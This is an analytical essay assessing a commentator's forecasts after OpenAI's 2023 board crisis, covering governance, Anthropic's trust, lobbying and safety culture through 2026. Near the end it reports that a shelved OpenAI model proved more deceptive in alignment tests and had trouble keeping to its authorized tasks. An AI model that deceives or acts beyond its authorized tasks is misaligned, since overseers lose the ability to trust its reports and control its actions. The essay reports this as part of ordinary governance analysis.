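OpenAI's competitors tried to exploit the crisis. At its annual conference in late November, AWS projected the words "Choice Matters" behind its chief executive, Adam Selipsky, as he warned customers against a cloud provider "beholden primarily to one model provider". He told *Wired* that the events at OpenAI showed "there will not be one model to rule them all" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*).

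Kantrowitz named Anthropic, Inflection and Google as possible winners. Inflection turned out to be the worst choice. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had invited OpenAI's staff to "come run with us". Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft hired him to lead its consumer AI business and took on most of his employees, roughly as it had been ready to do with OpenAI. Inflection survived as a much smaller company selling AI to businesses.

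Anthropic and Google did rise. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), and Google's newest model third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Read as a forecast that some competitor would catch up, Kantrowitz's last item on Wednesday came true, but it was a safe forecast because he added "or others" to his list and set no date.

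The crisis may not explain Anthropic's position in 2026 either. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google before the board fired Altman, and Kantrowitz wrote that OpenAI "was already vulnerable coming into the chaos". Customers also had other reasons to consider OpenAI's competitors. Fortune (2024) reported on a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found companies trying more models in 2024, often open-source ones. Sarah Wang, who co-wrote the survey, attributed OpenAI's earlier dominance to its head start, GPT-4's quality and its ease of use. Those advantages would have shrunk as competitors improved, even if the board had not fired Altman.

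Crediting the crisis with any gain for Anthropic would require knowing how many of the customers who called the company that weekend began paying it, how much they spent, and whether they would have come anyway. Neither Anthropic's ranking nor OpenAI's claim to have kept every customer provides that information.

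## What the board's failure meant for governing AI labs

Kantrowitz expected OpenAI's competitors to gain researchers as well as customers, because OpenAI had recruited its staff with a promise that its board could not keep. In Wednesday's newsletter, as reprinted by TheWrap, he wrote that OpenAI had offered recruits the chance to help build human-level AI with the assurance that "if things get unsafe, the board will step in". He called this "a win-win proposition that was ultimately a sham". When the board did step in, investors and "well-compensated employees" got the decision reversed within days.

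Kantrowitz was right that some people had believed the promise, but he wrote as if OpenAI had won over all its researchers with it. In *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Karen Hao, who had interviewed current and former employees, said that one group of staff joined because they thought the nonprofit "could slam the brakes on the commercialization". Another group came for the products, as they might have at any start-up.

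The firing was also an imperfect test of the promise. The directors said that Altman had not been candid, and the WilmerHale review later found that concerns about product safety had not prompted them to act. They never warned employees that a particular model was dangerous, and some employees might have sided with the board if they had. But the directors would have faced most of the pressures that defeated them whatever their reason for acting.

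### How the board lost

Employees had a great deal of money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the company would have been worth far less without its leaders. Microsoft estimated that taking on the whole team would cost $25 billion, an average of some $32 million for each of about 770 people, though the real amounts must have varied widely.

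Money was probably not the only reason staff turned against the board. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign, or watch the executive team quit. An explanation alone would have met the demand, but the directors didn't give one. Murati also joined the employees who demanded Altman's return (LegalTech News, 2024).

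The staff could threaten to quit because they had somewhere to go. Even before Microsoft offered them jobs, Altman's circle had begun planning a backup company called "Phoenix" at his house the morning after the firing, according to Farnam Street's introduction to an interview with Brockman. Employees who expected to keep the same colleagues and similar pay elsewhere had little to lose by signing the letter.

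Investors had less formal power than Kantrowitz's summary might suggest. OpenAI had warned them on its website to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", as Understanding AI pointed out. But the company needed more money each time it trained a larger model, which gave Microsoft continuing leverage. Sutskever told Kelsey Piper in 2019 that OpenAI had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit". Microsoft had also not yet paid everything it had pledged. Its $10 billion investment in 2023 came in installments, according to *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion article in Scientific American.

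That article was harsher than Kantrowitz's, calling the nonprofit "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism". This goes too far, because the board had enough power to win concessions. Altman's side had originally demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. By holding out, the board kept D'Angelo in his seat, got a say in choosing the new directors and secured an independent investigation. Altman and Brockman also lost their board seats.

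"Sham" is also too strong if it means that OpenAI never intended the board to have power. The directors had the legal authority to fire Altman and used it, but they had no way to keep the company running afterward. Platformer reported that they had hurried because they expected Altman to fight back, and had not planned for what would follow. They could have refused to resign and let most of the staff leave, but in Mowshowitz's account, Altman was willing to destroy the company and they were not. Kantrowitz's description of the board as "poorly structured" is easier to defend, because its one decisive power was so destructive that the directors themselves were unwilling to follow through with it.

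### Whether it was a coup

Kantrowitz called the firing a "boardroom coup" and Altman's return a "counter-coup". In his Monday newsletter, which also ran in TheWrap, he called Sutskever an "Altman coup participant". Many journalists used the word "coup" that week.

In *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply*, a Coda Story newsletter, Biddle wrote that the firing "was no coup", though it "did ultimately fail". Under OpenAI's unusual rules, the board's job was to hold the chief executive accountable to "all of humanity", not to investors or employees. Directors who thought he was failing in that responsibility "did their job and showed him the door".

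Biddle also relied on the then-common view that the directors thought Altman was building risky technology for profit. Later evidence does not support that account of their motives, but the objection does not depend on it, because the directors were also entitled to dismiss Altman for dishonesty. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their discretion.

Kantrowitz could answer that by "coup" he meant the manner of the firing, and the word is a fair enough description of how four directors removed a chairman and a chief executive secretly and without warning. But it fits badly with his own argument. If OpenAI promised researchers that the board would step in, then the board kept that promise by doing so, and calling this a coup treats Altman as the rightful ruler and the directors as usurpers. Mowshowitz also thinks the label is misleading, because Altman's allies used it to present the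 firing as an attempt by safety advocates to destroy OpenAI.

### Confidence in AI safety

On Monday Kantrowitz argued that the directors' mismanagement made safe human-level AI look "less feasible". He predicted a crisis of confidence in the AI safety field, "and reasonably so". Two days later he wrote that it was "hard to imagine anyone will have confidence in our ability to stop harmful AI".

Kantrowitz treated several doubts as one, though they need different evidence. The weekend was good evidence that the four directors who fired Altman were bad at corporate politics. It was some evidence that any board would struggle to restrain a company whose staff and backers wanted to go faster. But it had almost no bearing on whether engineers can make a very capable AI system behave safely, which depends on research that the firing neither advanced nor refuted.

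Kantrowitz weakened the broader conclusion by writing on Wednesday that "much of the blame rests with the specific individuals". To the extent that four people's poor judgment caused the failure, it shows less about other boards, and still less about AI safety as a field. Casey Newton had urged similar caution in Platformer the weekend before. He agreed that the board had "botched its role badly", but warned against hastily blaming nonprofit governance in general, because someone still had to weigh OpenAI's commercial success against its effects on the public.

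The narrower doubt about boards has lasted. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) looked back on the crisis three years later and wrote that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear". But since the crisis, OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety commitments, appointed independent directors and set up committees that are supposed to intervene when something goes wrong. Confidence in AI companies' ability to govern themselves fell, as Kantrowitz expected, but the safety field kept growing.

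### Where the researchers went

Kantrowitz predicted that competitors would recruit researchers "who otherwise might've gone to OpenAI". His only example was Meta, whose chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was promoting the idea that its open-source work would make it an unexpected winner. Meta was an odd choice because a researcher who had wanted a board able to stop dangerous work would not find one there, and models released openly can't be recalled.

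The best-known departures came six months later, in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. The two had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Both men chose companies that promoted themselves mainly on safety, which fits Kantrowitz's reasoning better than his own example does.

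Sutskever's and Leike's departures are still weak support for Kantrowitz's prediction as written. They were leaving OpenAI, but the prediction was about people who might never join. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and would have had to keep working for him, so he had reasons to leave that few others shared. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power, but he did not say that the board's defeat had changed his mind.

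Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had been "effectively purged" and that most of its strongest alignment researchers had left. That suggests the loss went well beyond two people, though Mowshowitz gives no count and says many excellent safety researchers remained. A proper test of Kantrowitz's forecast would compare the job offers that researchers accepted and refused before and after November 2023, but no one has published such a comparison.

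### Investors and unusual boards

On Monday Kantrowitz predicted that the weekend would probably end "wacky" governance arrangements like OpenAI's, or at least make investors think harder before putting money into them.

After the firing, investors reportedly began demanding that OpenAI give up its quasi-nonprofit status, according to Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that a funding round in autumn 2024 contractually required OpenAI to restructure within two years, and that a later round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank set a deadline of the end of 2025. Altman's original plan would have made the business fully independent of the nonprofit board.

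That part of the plan failed. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, to block it (Fortune, 2025). After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company".

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The change removed the limit on investors' returns, but the nonprofit whose board had fired Altman kept control. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it holds 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors.

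OpenAI also agreed with California's attorney general that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could halt the release of a model, even one that met the company's own safety thresholds. This is a considerable improvement on the 2023 arrangement because directors worried about a model can now stop its release without removing the chief executive and setting off another revolt.

The committee's independence is less certain. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a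 model is safe enough to release.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is the clearest counterexample to the stronger prediction. In September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis, it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. Kantrowitz did not mention Anthropic's own unusual structure in either newsletter.

Ortutay (2026) explained in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust's five trustees vote as a unit through a single special share, which pays them nothing and cannot be sold. They elect three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could break a tie, but a committee the founders are expected to control must consent to the nomination. The trust's majority therefore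 partly depends on the founders' agreement. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that directors appointed by the trust became a majority only in April 2026.

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a Reuters report that KSL ran as *Who controls powerful AI?* described a company that had "insulated itself from investor pressure". Investors bought the shares anyway. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the sale a month later raised about $117 billion after fees, and the shares closed at $88.91 on the second day of trading, above the offer price of $83. Ortutay noted that shareholders generally dislike such arrangements, but the company's fast growth evidently mattered more to them. OpenAI, still under its nonprofit, filed confidentially for its own share sale in June 2026, Fortune reported.

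| | OpenAI, November 2023 | OpenAI, since October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the company's directors | The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors | The nonprofit foundation | The trust elects three, other shareholders three; the seventh needs the consent of both sides |
| Who normally decides on a release | Management, with a joint Microsoft committee for risky cases | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
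| Check on that decision | The board could fire the chief executive | The foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The board and trust must approve certain risk reports |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |

It is unclear whether Anthropic's trust would do better than OpenAI's old board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions. Trustees who disagreed with management would have to start removing directors, and might be unable to remove a majority. OpenAI's board was in a similar position in 2023, when it could fire Altman but had few less drastic powers.

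Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes one lesser power. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if they want to go ahead largely because other companies' systems already pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve. Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms, since they would need to hold 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year before suing. Sharma asks whether any of these rules would survive a missed revenue target. No public dispute between Anthropic's trust and its management has tested this yet, and the trustees would face the same threat of a staff walkout that OpenAI's directors did.

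### OpenAI in Washington

Kantrowitz argued that OpenAI's structure had helped Altman lobby lawmakers by implying that OpenAI was "the AI safety company, not the for-profit". After the board's defeat, Kantrowitz expected OpenAI to become "one of the pack" and lose some of its influence on policy.

He was right that it had influence to lose. Hao told Hendrix that policymakers had been "heavily leaning on" AI companies, "and OpenAI in particular", for advice on how to regulate them. She saw the results in President Biden's executive order on AI, signed less than three weeks before the firing, and hoped the crisis would make officials consult more widely.

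Altman's access to government did not noticeably shrink. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed him to a new advisory board on AI safety, along with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In January 2025 he stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. No other AI developer had a comparable event that week.

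Altman's message changed. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's policy statements had stopped mentioning the worst risks of advanced AI and had turned to seeking government cooperation and funding. On that reading, Altman gave up the role of safety advocate and kept his influence by offering investment. Kantrowitz had assumed that Altman's influence depended on his being a safety advocate. The change also coincided with a new administration that had little interest in AI safety, so it is hard to attribute to a board fight fourteen months earlier.

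The attorneys general's intervention is better evidence that OpenAI's special status had become a burden. They had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI was a charity, and they used that authority to obtain conditions that an ordinary company would not have faced.

### A less cautious OpenAI?

Kantrowitz predicted that OpenAI's new structure would be "less safety-focused", and events in the first year supported him. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of the team's leaders left, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI later dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to an article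 in The Conversation listed in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Governance Battle*.

Although Mowshowitz is one of Altman's severest critics, he judged in 2025 that OpenAI had published strong safety documents and handled its product releases more responsibly than many of its competitors, though less responsibly than Anthropic.

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. Holding back a flagship model is expensive for a company in a close race, so the decision is difficult to reconcile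 with a simple story of decline. It reflects well on management, but because the standards were the company's own, it doesn't show that the foundation could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the conflicting accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

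Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right, and a company may have good reasons to protect confidential information. But the three also wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissal could discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. The foundation's committee can halt a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger, and the old board's experience with Altman suggests the committee should not rely on the chief executive alone to report it.
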